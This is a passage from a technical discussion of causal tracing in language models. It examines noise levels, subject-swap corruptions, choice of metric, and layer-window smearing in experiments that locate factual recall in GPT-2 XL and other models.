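The noise must be strong enough to stop the network from giving the correct answer, or there is nothing to restore. But noisy embeddings are unlike anything in the network's training, and stronger noise is more likely to disrupt computation unrelated to the fact.

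### What the noise does to an embedding

A short calculation shows why the multiple matters. Suppose an embedding $x$ has $d$ independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and we add noise $\varepsilon$ whose entries are also independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $k\sigma$. The cosine of the angle between $x$ and $x + \varepsilon$ measures how much of the original direction remains. It is 1 if the direction is unchanged and close to 0 if the two vectors are unrelated.

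$$\cos(x,\, x+\varepsilon) = \frac{x\cdot x + x\cdot \varepsilon}{|x|\,|x+\varepsilon|} \approx \frac{d\sigma^2}{\sqrt{d}\,\sigma \cdot \sqrt{d\,(1+k^2)}\,\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

The term $x\cdot\varepsilon$ drops out because it is a sum of many positive and negative products that mostly cancel.

| Noise, in standard deviations ($k$) | Cosine with the original | Share of the squared length that comes from the original |
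|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4% |

At one standard deviation, the vector is half original and half noise. At three, it is nine tenths noise.

Real embeddings fit these assumptions only roughly. Their entries are correlated and may not average zero. Some tokens also have longer vectors, and the same noise changes the direction of a longer vector less. In GPT-2 XL, the method adds the noise to the sum of a token vector and a position vector, which is longer than the token vector alone. The cosine ignores length, but this is less of a problem because each module rescales its input before using it.

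A cosine of 0.32 is still far from zero for GPT-2 XL's embeddings, which have 1,600 entries. Two unrelated random vectors of that length typically have a cosine within about 0.025 of zero. Under the same assumptions, comparing the noised vector with all 50,000 or so vectors in the vocabulary would nearly always identify the right token. Noise of three standard deviations therefore leaves the token identifiable in principle, and presumably works because the network never learned to identify tokens from noised embeddings. So some of the 8.47% average probability that the right answer keeps in the corrupted run may come from remnants of the subject, not only from the rest of the prompt.

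### Weaker noise and other shapes

Meng and colleagues tried other kinds of noise to see whether their results depended on this one. With noise of one standard deviation, the total effect was too small for them to read the indirect effects, because the network could still answer well enough that there was little left to restore.

They also tried uniform noise, which takes every value within three standard deviations of zero with equal probability. The effects were smaller but still usable, as the calculation would suggest. A uniform distribution's standard deviation is its half-width divided by $\sqrt{3}$, which here gives about 1.7 times that of the embeddings and a cosine of 0.5.

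Noise with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings also gave smaller but usable effects. The formula doesn't cover this noise because its entries are correlated. It is largest in the directions where real tokens differ most, so it may make one token look like another more efficiently than noise spread evenly over all directions.

The strong effect of the MLPs at the early site also survived the earlier check with noise on one more token after the subject.

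These checks suggest that GPT-2 XL's early site doesn't depend on the exact shape of the noise. But Heimersheim and Nanda call the method highly sensitive to the noise level, and write in a footnote that noise just slightly weaker than in the original work lets the model recover the right answer. They credit this observation to Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, but the experiments in that paper all use three standard deviations. That leaves Heimersheim and Nanda as the only source for the remark, and they give no figures for it. Nanda is an author of both papers, so it may come from unpublished trials.

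The uniform noise still gave readable effects at a standard deviation of 1.7, which is some evidence against a sharp threshold just below three, at least for GPT-2 XL on average. Individual facts could still have sharp thresholds, but an average over 1,000 prompts would hide them if they differed from prompt to prompt.

### Which number goes into the code?

Meng and colleagues write the noise distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0; \nu)$ and set $\nu$ to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The second parameter in this notation is usually the variance, so it is ambiguous whether $\nu$ is the variance or the standard deviation of the noise. Zhang and Nanda use the same notation. Park and Jo avoid the ambiguity by writing $\mathcal{N}(0, \nu^2)$ with $\nu = 3\sigma$.

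The front page of the original code, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, gives no noise size. Arora's reimplementation draws numbers from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and multiplies them by 0.1346, so 0.1346 is the standard deviation of the noise. The embeddings of GPT-2 XL have a standard deviation of about 0.045. Someone who took 0.1346 for a variance would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.367, more than eight times that of the embeddings, and the noised embeddings would have a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with the originals.

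The published values do not all agree with the rule:

| Model | Source | Noise size | In standard deviations of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Arora | 0.1346 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meng and colleagues, in one version of the appendix | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-J | Hase and colleagues | 0.094 | 3, if they applied the rule |
| GPT-J | Meng and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.8, if 0.094 is 3 |
| GPT-NeoX | Meng and colleagues | 0.03 | unclear |

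An earlier version of the paper gives the noise size for GPT-2 XL as 0.1 in its appendix but as three standard deviations in its main text. The final version gives three standard deviations in both places but reports the same fall in probability, so it is uncertain which noise size produced the published averages. The difference is modest, since the cosine between the original and noised embeddings is 0.41 with noise of 0.1 and 0.32 with three standard deviations.

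The gap for GPT-J is larger. Meng and colleagues chose 0.025 to match the magnitude of the model's embeddings, while Hase and colleagues used 0.094, nearly four times as much, and cite Meng and colleagues for it. Confusing variance with standard deviation does not explain the gap, because a variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of 0.158, which is about as far above 0.094 as 0.025 is below it. If 0.094 is three standard deviations of the embeddings, Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J with noise of less than one, a level they had found too weak in GPT-2 XL. Yet they report that the traces of the two models look similar. If 0.025 is three standard deviations, Hase and colleagues used about eleven, which would leave a cosine of only 0.09 between the original and noised embeddings. Measuring the spread of GPT-J's embeddings would show which value is three standard deviations.

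Researchers who apply the rule correctly must still choose which embeddings to measure. Park and Jo use those of subject tokens and estimate the value once per model. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) use the whole embedding matrix, which gives a rare word fragment the same weight as a common name. If the vectors of rare and common tokens differ in scale, the two procedures give different amounts of noise even though both fit the same description.

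### The risks of strong noise

If the noise is too weak, the experimenter can see this from the small total effect. Strong noise produces a large total effect, but it's harder to tell whether the network lost information about the subject or stopped working normally.

Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of such a breakdown in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". A few attention heads near the end of the network copy the right name to the output. In clean runs, they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", that weight falls to 0.26, close to the 0.21 they give the first "John".

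On its own, this proves little, because noise on the second "John" hides which name occurs twice, and even a working network might not favor either name without that information. Zhang and Nanda's second test is stronger evidence. They restored the outputs of the heads that normally steer the copying heads. This recovered only about half of the lost difference in score between the two names when the corruption was noise, but all of it when the corruption was a real name. So the noise seems to have damaged something besides the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and because they never varied the noise, it doesn't show whether a smaller amount would have avoided the damage.

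Very strong corruption also hides states that work against the right answer. A probability can't fall below zero, so the indirect effect of a state can never be lower than minus the corrupted probability:

$$IE_{i,l} \ge -P_*[o]$$

In Hase and colleagues' Space Needle example, the corrupted run gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.001. Restoring a state could therefore lower that probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the state was strong evidence against the answer. Meng and colleagues could see that restoring a state at "Electric" made "Tokyo" less likely only because the corrupted run had left the probability of "Tokyo" high enough to fall noticeably. Zhang and Nanda show that measuring differences in score instead of probabilities avoids this limit.

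Networks vary widely in how much noise they tolerate. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests on a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. The researchers added noise of between 0.05 and 2.0 standard deviations to the measured momenta and energies. At every noise level, the network classified the jets as ordinary background with high confidence, even when the researchers rebuilt physically valid momenta after adding the noise. They attribute this to a tightly clustered dataset and training without artificially varied examples, which left even slightly altered jets far from the training data.

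Noise of one standard deviation disrupts GPT-2 XL too little, while the jet classifier collapsed at a twentieth of a standard deviation. The comparison is loose, because the first experiment added noise to learned embeddings and the second to physical measurements. But it shows that some networks may have no usable range between too little and too much noise, and that a multiple of the standard deviation that suits one model may not suit another.

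Lu and colleagues traced two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Mixtral-8x7B, whose layers send each token to a few of several alternative MLPs. They report that their qualitative results held at other noise sizes, but they checked this only at the sites they had already selected with noise of three standard deviations. The check shows that the effects at these sites are not specific to one noise size. It doesn't show whether weaker or stronger noise would have led them to select different layers, which would require repeating the whole search at each noise size.

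### Comparing traces

A raw AIE is hard to interpret without the total effect, because the noise determines how much there is to restore. The AIE of 8.7 points at GPT-2 XL's early site is almost half of what the noise removed, but in a model that lost 60 points, it would be only about 15% of the loss. Two models' AIEs may therefore differ because of their confidence in the clean run or their sensitivity to noise, rather than the importance of the restored state.

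Dividing by the total effect, as Park and Jo do, removes the difference in scale but not the dependence on noise. Suppose that a clean run gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and that restoring a certain state always recovers half of the loss, measured in log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Weak noise lowers the probability to 70% and strong noise to 5%. The probabilities are invented, but the rest follows from them:

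| | Corrupted run | Restored run | Indirect effect | Fraction of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 70% | 82% | 12 points | 60% |
| Strong noise | 5% | 41% | 36 points | 42% |

The state has the same function in both rows, but stronger noise triples its indirect effect and lowers its fraction by almost a third. Fractions from two studies are therefore comparable only if the noise did similar damage in both.

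Even noise of three standard deviations can leave some total effects so small that the fractions become unstable. This happened in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which applies causal tracing to how language models evaluate sources and averages over ten draws. In response, the researchers replaced values beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles with the values at those percentiles. Unlike Saynova and colleagues, they accept fractions above 1 and interpret them as amplification beyond the clean result.

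Readers of a causal trace therefore need the standard deviation of the noise as a plain number, the set of embeddings behind it, and the average probability of the answer in both the clean and the corrupted run. They also need the number of noise draws, although its importance depends on what the trace is for. If $N$ facts differ in their true effect with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and independent draws for the same fact differ by $s$, then with $m$ draws per fact the standard error of the AIE is

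$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{m}\right)}$$

If, for illustration, $\tau$ and $s$ are both 20 points, going from one draw to ten lowers the error of an average over 1,000 facts only from 0.9 to 0.7 points. For a map of a single fact, it lowers the error due to the noise from 20 points to about 6. One draw can therefore be enough for a large average, but it is risky for an individual trace like the one in Arora's notebook.

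A single draw of noise causes a different problem if it also decides which facts enter the sample. Lu and colleagues kept only facts for which the noise did enough damage, then used the same draw in the experiment. Some facts will have passed because that draw happened to be unusually harmful to them, so the total effect in the sample is probably larger than fresh noise would produce. Selecting facts with one draw and tracing them with another would remove this bias.

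## Does the peak remain when another subject replaces the noise?

The checks on the corruption so far replaced one kind of noise with another. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in another subject, which leaves an ordinary sentence. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", they run the network on "The Colosseum is in", so the corrupted run answers "Rome". They then restore states saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt and check whether the answer moves back towards "Paris". They call this symmetric token replacement, or subject swap for short.

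### Removing a subject or supplying a rival

Noise leaves the network without a usable subject, and the trace shows which states can supply one. When another subject replaces the noise, the network has a usable subject and assigns high probability to the wrong answer, Rome. A restored state must therefore outweigh the evidence for Rome as well as provide evidence for Paris.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts other information. Spoofing can make a network treat one input as another, or push it into a state that no training input produced. Noise is meant to delete information, but it may also accidentally push the network into such a state. Swapping in another subject is meant to make the network treat the input as a different one.

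A swap also leaves unchanged whatever the two subjects have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country the person leads. Parts of the network that detect a political leader, or determine that the answer should be a country, behave the same way in both runs, so restoring them changes nothing. Noise on the name also hides the fact that the subject is a politician. Because noise hides more information about the subject than a swap does, the two traces can differ even if both are accurate.

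Neither corruption changes the relation. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), which exchanges internal values between factual prompts, the first MLP had a sensitivity score of 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation. The score was 0.172 when only the relation differed, but 0.081 when only the subject differed. An experimenter who changed only the subject would therefore underrate that MLP's part in the task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make the general point that a component's importance score depends on which corrupted input the experimenter compares with the clean one.

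### The result on 145 pairs

For their test on facts, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts from the two datasets of Meng and colleagues. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. One pair is about which companies developed the Wii MotionPlus and the Chromebook Pixel, and another is about which sports Honus Wagner and Don Shula play. GPT-2 XL gives the right answers an average probability of 49.0%, well above the average in the original sample. Each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda also ran the noise experiment on the same prompts, so differences between the traces can't come from differences in the facts.

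Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time, produced the familiar peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. GPT-2 Large, a smaller model of the same family, showed the same disparity with windows of three and five.

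Both corruptions also gave large effects in the lowest three layers. Zhang and Nanda set these effects aside because GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output regardless of the task.

This is a serious problem for the original finding, since the peak in the middle-layer MLPs was the main reason to place factual recall there. But we would expect some measures to show a lower peak even if the network worked identically in both experiments, so it matters which measure Zhang and Nanda used.

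### How much of the gap comes from the measure?

Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is the right answer's score minus the rival's. They normalized the logit difference by the total change so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Noise does not produce a rival answer, so for the noise runs they used the rival from the subject swap.

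Suppose the score of "Paris" is 7 points above that of "Rome" in the clean run, close to GPT-2 XL's average of 6.85 on these pairs. In the swapped run it is then about 7 points below. Noise that erased the subject completely would leave the two scores equal on average. If the contributions of different parts of the network add up, and a window of MLPs carries a fifth of the evidence about the subject, restoring that window after noise adds 1.4 points for Paris. Restoring it after a swap also removes the 1.4 points it contributed for Rome, so the difference changes by 2.8 points.

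| | Noise | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference, corrupted run | 0 | −7 |
| Score difference, restored run | 1.4 | −4.2 |
| Share of the total change recovered | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of "Paris", counting only the two answers | 50% → 80% | 0.1% → 1.5% |

When measured by probability, this window appears about twenty times as important in the noise experiment as in the replacement experiment, but the two experiments agree exactly on the divided score difference. If the choice of measure fully explained the disparity, it should disappear under the score difference, but Zhang and Nanda found it with both measures.

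The network must therefore respond differently to the two corruptions. One possibility is that restored outputs have less effect when they conflict with a coherent subject. After a swap, the other layers at the last subject token still process the Colosseum, and later layers may largely ignore a few restored outputs that don't fit. After noise, there is no coherent subject for them to conflict with. Another possibility, which worries Zhang and Nanda, is that noise breaks the network's normal processing, so restoring an output partly repairs damage unrelated to the fact.

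### Signs that noise damages the machinery

Their evidence comes mainly from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small described earlier, where noise left the copying heads with little preference between the right name and the wrong one. That result alone could be due to missing information. In the swapped runs, however, the heads kept their usual pattern and attended to the other name, as they would in a network working normally.

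Restoring the heads that steer the copying heads reversed the whole loss after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The copying heads' attention also returned almost to normal after the swap, but not after noise. This suggests that, after noise, other damaged information was still reaching the copying heads.

Noise also reversed the measured effect of one attention head in the first layer. This head normally helps the network answer by detecting that a name has occurred twice, but under noise it appeared to make the answer worse when the researchers measured its effect by probability. Noise had largely removed the head's attention to the earlier occurrence of the name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that early heads are affected most because they receive the noised embeddings directly.

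In a task about years, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Noise and swaps picked out mostly different attention heads on this task. The heads found with swaps largely matched those that earlier researchers had found by more careful methods, while the heads found with noise mostly did not.

These tests show that noise can disturb GPT-2 small in ways that mislead an experimenter. None of them involves a fact or an MLP at a subject token, so extending this finding to the layer-16 peak in GPT-2 XL is an inference. Zhang and Nanda say that they do not claim the noise results are illusory or overly inflated.

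A more recent comparison suggests that noise can visibly corrupt a model's output without changing the main conclusions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that noise produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, in 6 of 10 test cases. When the researchers replaced the trigger with neutral words and repeated their core measurements, all of their structural findings held.

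*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) compares noise with matched pairs of safe and unsafe images in three vision-language models, which take both images and text. Adding noise of three standard deviations to the image embeddings gave a weaker contrast than using a matched image. When the noise did change the model's verdict, restoring the state at the last token located the decisive layer within two layers of the result from image pairs. This is less reassuring about the early site than about the late one, which partly follows from the experiment's design under any corruption.

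### Why swaps don't settle the matter

Noise can also produce weaker peaks than swapped numbers do, so one cannot simply discount the peaks it gives. Zhang and Nanda tested both corruptions on arithmetic in GPT-J. They gave the model two solved problems and a third to complete, corrupted the numbers in the third, and restored one MLP at a time at the last token of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda conclude that the choice of corruption affects results rather unpredictably.

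The replacement subject's name must also have the same number of tokens as the original, or the positions in the two prompts won't line up and a saved state will go to the wrong place. Zhang and Nanda's dataset pairs the Eiffel Tower with the Kinkakuji Temple, and both prompts are 11 tokens long. It is harder to ensure that the two subjects are comparable. The dataset also pairs the Schreckhorn, a mountain, with Afghanistan, a country, in prompts about which continent each is in. These two share much less than two landmarks do, so swapping them removes more information about the original subject. An average over many pairs therefore mixes narrow changes with broad ones.

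Li and Janson object that building such pairs takes human judgement for every new task and may be impossible for some. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, automates part of the work. It can generate entity swaps for factual prompts and filters out pairs whose token counts differ. The filter solves the alignment problem but narrows the sample, because it removes subjects that have no partner of the same token length.

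Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps because the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence, so the network could normally reach every state in the corrupted run. That is no longer guaranteed once the experimenter restores activations from the clean run. For example, adding MLP outputs for the Eiffel Tower to a running sum that otherwise describes the Colosseum may give a vector that no sentence would produce.

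Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a simple example to show how two natural states can combine into an unnatural one. Suppose all natural states lie within a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues also measured departures from natural states in real language models under three common interventions. They stress that a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but does harm when it activates a pathway the network never normally uses, because the experiment may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

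Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often this happens by forcing later neurons back into the range they have in natural runs with the same output, then checking whether the model still gave the same answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions between natural prompts depended on activity outside that range. This result supports using swaps, although the tasks involved grammar, pronouns and names instead of facts. The test can also miss abnormal combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

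With similar prompts, it also matters less whether the experimenter restores a component or knocks it out. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, once by restoring each head and once by knocking it out. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the corruption only exchanged the names, and 0.509 when it replaced all of them with unrelated names. But replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes the whole subject, so it may be closer to replacing all the names than to exchanging them.

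Li and Janson tried a third corruption on facts in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a constant. They trained the constant to let the network recover the answer as well as possible from the restored component. On their test prompts, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The table shows how much of the lost probability came back when they restored five attention layers at the last token of the prompt.

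| Restored attention layers | Noise | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average of windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

For attention at the end of the prompt, noise gave nearly every window some effect, while the constant separated the important layers from the rest. Noise therefore made factual recall harder to locate there, although for MLPs at the subject it gave a clearer peak than swaps did. The constant is no more natural an input than noise, which suggests that a corruption can work well without being a real sentence, provided it doesn't disrupt the rest of the network. But Li and Janson trained the constant for the best recovery, so the percentages favour each component.

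Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in another subject when possible, and using noise when tokens can't be aligned or no comparable subject exists. Despite this advice, Lu and colleagues used noise to trace facts in 2026, as did Park and Jo.

### Facts traced with swaps in newer models

Recent work on facts has tended to use either noise or subject swaps, so the direct comparison between them still comes mainly from the 145 pairs. Swaps alone can still show whether the subject tokens and the early to middle layers matter without noise.

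In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two much more recent models. First they copied the subject's state at one layer into all higher layers, and found the lowest layer for which the model still gave the answer. Then they tried to skip layers below that point, filling them with states from a matched subject that has a different answer.

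In one example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the rival subject is Bill Gates. The model still answers "German" when Merkel's embedding goes straight to layer 4 and the output of layer 4 goes straight to layer 8, while the skipped layers hold states for Gates. If the embedding goes straight to layer 5 instead, the model answers "English".

For most facts, the necessary processing ended in the early to middle layers. This result, obtained without noise, agrees with the broad location that Meng and colleagues found. But the processing took several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most facts at least one other set of layers could do the same processing.

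A process like this could produce the weak peak that Zhang and Nanda saw. Restoring five neighbouring MLPs would supply only some of the steps, while the remaining layers would still process the rival subject. Hochman and colleagues did not run the noise experiment, so this is only a plausible link between the two results. They also replaced the states of the whole subject, so their experiment does not isolate the last token's contribution.

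### Is the last subject token still special?

Zhang and Nanda addressed this by restoring MLP outputs at every token, again in windows of five layers. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the total effect was larger at the last subject token.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by score difference |
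|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise and probability, the combination Meng and colleagues used, the last subject token clearly has the largest effect. With the same noise and the score difference, the middle subject tokens have a larger effect in total. The claim that MLPs matter most at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the choice of measure. Using probability also favoured the last token in tests on GPT-J.

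This happens because the gain in probability depends on the starting probability as well as the change in score. Suppose restoring a middle token adds 2 to the right answer's score and restoring the last token adds 3, a ratio of 1.5. If the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 10%, the gains are 35 and 59 percentage points, a ratio of 1.7. If it starts at 0.1%, the gains are about 0.6 and 1.9 points, a ratio of almost 3. Measuring in probability therefore exaggerates the stronger state's lead, and more so when the corruption makes the right answer less likely. A swap usually leaves the right answer with very little probability because most of it goes to the rival, which fits the larger drop from 4.33 to 1.22.

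Surprisingly, the last token stands out more with swaps than with noise on both measures, which strengthens the evidence that this token matters. Swaps also weaken the evidence that a particular group of middle layers is special.

The ratio of 0.77 is also limited because it comes from totals over all layers, including the lowest, where the first MLP has a large effect regardless of the task. A middle token could therefore have a large total without any peak in the middle layers. The ratios also describe MLP outputs, not whole hidden states, for which Meng and colleagues reported their strongest effects at the last subject token. The score difference removes the large margin between the tokens. The MLPs at the middle of a name may contribute about as much as those at its end, for example by helping to assemble its pieces.

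## What changes when a run of layers is restored instead of one?

Restoring a single MLP or attention output in GPT-2 XL had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring outputs at a time. For the result at layer $l$, they restored the outputs of layers $l-4$ to $l+5$ at one token, leaving out any beyond the first or last layer. Their MLP peak at layer 17 is therefore the joint effect of restoring ten MLP outputs, from layers 13 to 22.

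Hidden states need no such window, because each one is a running sum. With layers numbered from 0, the state after layer 15 is the sum of 33 vectors (the embedding, 16 attention outputs and 16 MLP outputs). Restoring that state replaces all 33, so it in effect restores a very wide window, from the embedding through layer 15. Restoring only the MLP output of layer 15 replaces one vector and leaves the other 32 as they were in the corrupted run.

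Restoring several hidden states in a row can still add to the effect of restoring one. After a single restored state, the next layers start to mix in information from damaged tokens, and further restorations undo this. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) restored hidden states in windows of two and four layers in two models that read values off bar charts, because restoring one layer may underestimate how long information stays recoverable. They warn that restoring a window is a new experiment, whose result is neither the sum nor the average of the single-layer results, and that a larger effect doesn't show that every layer in the window plays the same role.

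### How one layer can look like ten

Suppose that only the MLP in layer 17 mattered. Every window labelled from 12 to 21 would contain it, so the plot would have a plateau ten layers wide. A reader couldn't identify layer 17 from this plateau. It wouldn't be exactly in the middle, because each window reaches one layer further above its label than below it.

The labels also depend on the code. For a window of ten, Arora's reimplementation restores layers $l-5$ to $l+4$, one layer lower than the range Meng and colleagues state. With that code, the same plateau would run from 13 to 22. A one-layer shift doesn't matter much for a claim about a broad range, but it does matter to someone who wants to pick a single layer from the plot.

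The plot can be more misleading when two layers matter. Suppose layers 12 and 21 each contribute 3 points and the others contribute nothing. Of these two layers, the windows labelled 7 to 15 contain only layer 12, those labelled 17 to 25 contain only layer 21, and the window labelled 16 contains both. If the contributions add up, the plot is 3 points high from 7 to 25, except at 16, where it reaches 6. The plot therefore peaks at layer 16, even though the MLP in that layer contributes nothing.

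More generally, let $e_k$ be the contribution of layer $k$ and assume again that contributions add up. The height of the plot at $l$ is then

$$W(l) = \sum_{k=l-4}^{l+5} e_k \qquad\text{so}\qquad W(l) - W(l-1) = e_{l+5} - e_{l-5}$$

Moving the window up by one layer adds one layer at the top and drops one at the bottom. For the plot to peak at layer 17, layer 22 must contribute at least as much as layer 12, and layer 13 at least as much as layer 23. Neither condition involves layer 17, so the plot could peak there even if layer 17 itself contributed nothing.

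Averaging over facts also makes it harder to tell which layers matter. A broad peak could mean that each fact relies on several layers, or that each relies on a single layer that varies from fact to fact. Restoring a single MLP has a negligible effect on average, which is evidence against the second explanation, because restoring the one MLP a fact relies on should recover its answer. But this evidence holds only if the effect is negligible for individual facts too. If the decisive layers were spread widely enough, the average over 1,000 facts would be small at every layer.

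Smearing can also distort a count of how many facts have a narrow location. Hase and colleagues restored windows of five layers in GPT-J and took each layer's largest effect across the tokens. They called a fact concentrated if at most three layers, besides the one with the highest effect, reached half that effect. Only 74 of 652 facts, or 11%, passed. But a fact that depended on exactly one MLP in the middle of the network would fail, because the five windows containing that MLP would all have the same effect, leaving four layers besides the highest when the limit is three. The 11% may therefore be too low, and it can't be read as the share of facts that depend on a single layer.

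### The ends of the network

Near the first and last layers, part of the window falls outside the network, so the experimenter restores fewer outputs. In GPT-2 XL, the window labelled 0 covers only layers 0 to 5. The windows labelled 4 to 42 are full.

Hase and colleagues traced individual facts in GPT-J, whose 28 layers they number from 1. With ten-layer windows, the effect for many facts peaked at layer 5 or layer 24. When they used smaller windows, these clusters of peaks moved towards layers 1 and 28. They attribute this pattern mainly to the clipping of windows at either end of the network.

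The window labelled 5 covers layers 1 to 10, so it restores everything that the windows labelled 1 to 4 restore, and more. If the additional outputs help even slightly, it has a larger effect than those windows. The effect would then peak at layer 5 even for a fact that depends almost entirely on layer 1. Many peaks at layer 5 may therefore show only that the important layers are near the bottom of the network.

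Shortened windows near the first and last layers do not explain the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL, which is at layer 17, far from both ends. The problem is worse in shallower networks. A window of ten layers covers 21% of GPT-2 XL but 36% of GPT-J, where only 19 of the 28 positions have a full window.

Niu and colleagues avoid clipping by using only full windows, and they place each result at the window's exact midpoint, which may lie between two layers. This convention would put the peak in GPT-2 XL at 17.5. Coverage is still uneven, because the first and last layers each belong to only one window while a middle layer belongs to several. Niu and colleagues also report results for single layers, which avoid both clipping and uneven coverage.

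### Why a window can exceed the sum of its layers

So far the examples have assumed that contributions add up. Measured in probability, they usually don't, even if the layers work independently.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.08 in the corrupted run. Suppose also that each restored MLP output adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the right answer, whatever else the experimenter restores. Restoring one output then raises the probability by about 0.045. Restoring ten raises it by about 0.85, well above the 0.45 we would get by multiplying the single gain by ten.

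| Outputs restored | Probability of the right answer | Joint gain | Sum of single gains | Joint gain divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1.87 |

The layers in this model don't interact, so the excess comes entirely from the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities, which is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. Starting from a probability of 0.08, one small increase in log-odds has little effect, but several together move the probability into the steep part. The ratio falls slightly between five and ten outputs because the probability is approaching its upper limit.

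Real layers can also interact. A restored output changes the input to later modules, and these do not respond in proportion. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of knocking out several components equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. The same algebra applies to restoring them. With $IE(S)$ for the effect of restoring the set of layers $S$, the equation for two layers is

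$$IE(\{A,B\}) = IE(\{A\}) + IE(\{B\}) + I(A,B)$$

A window of three layers has 4 such interaction terms, a window of five has 26, and a window of ten has 1,013. Single-layer results do not determine any of them.

The interactions can also be negative. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that knocking out the 26 attention heads known to take part in the name-completion task reduced the score difference between the right and wrong names by about 4.8. Knocking out all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model find the right name when the 26 were intact, but pushed it towards the wrong one when the 26 were knocked out. A larger intervention can therefore have a smaller effect, so restoring a wider window of layers need not give a higher peak. In GPT-J, though, Hase and colleagues found that the effects did grow with window size.

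Even whole hidden states can show a clear positive interaction. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how the OLMo-2 language models represent instructions. They replaced the instruction in a prompt with a filler token and gave that token the hidden state saved from the end of the instruction, at either one layer or two. In a task that required the model to state whether an animal can fly, inserting the states of layers 3 and 7 together improved the rank of the right answer in the 1-billion-parameter models far more than inserting either alone.

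Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that, across their models and tasks, pairs of layers had a significantly larger effect than the sum of the two layers' single effects. This held for the answer's raw score as well as its rank, so the curve in the table cannot fully explain it. The experiment concerned instructions, so it doesn't establish the same for facts. But they warn more generally that testing components one at a time can undervalue a component whose effect depends on another.

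### Single layers and windows in GPT-2 XL

For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda directly compared restoring one layer with restoring a run of layers, using the 145 pairs of prompts from their test of subject swaps. They restored the MLP output at the last subject token one layer at a time. When they corrupted the subject with noise and measured probability, the combination used in 2022, the effect peaked only weakly, at layer 15. With subject swaps or the score difference, the middle layers also had a weak peak or none.

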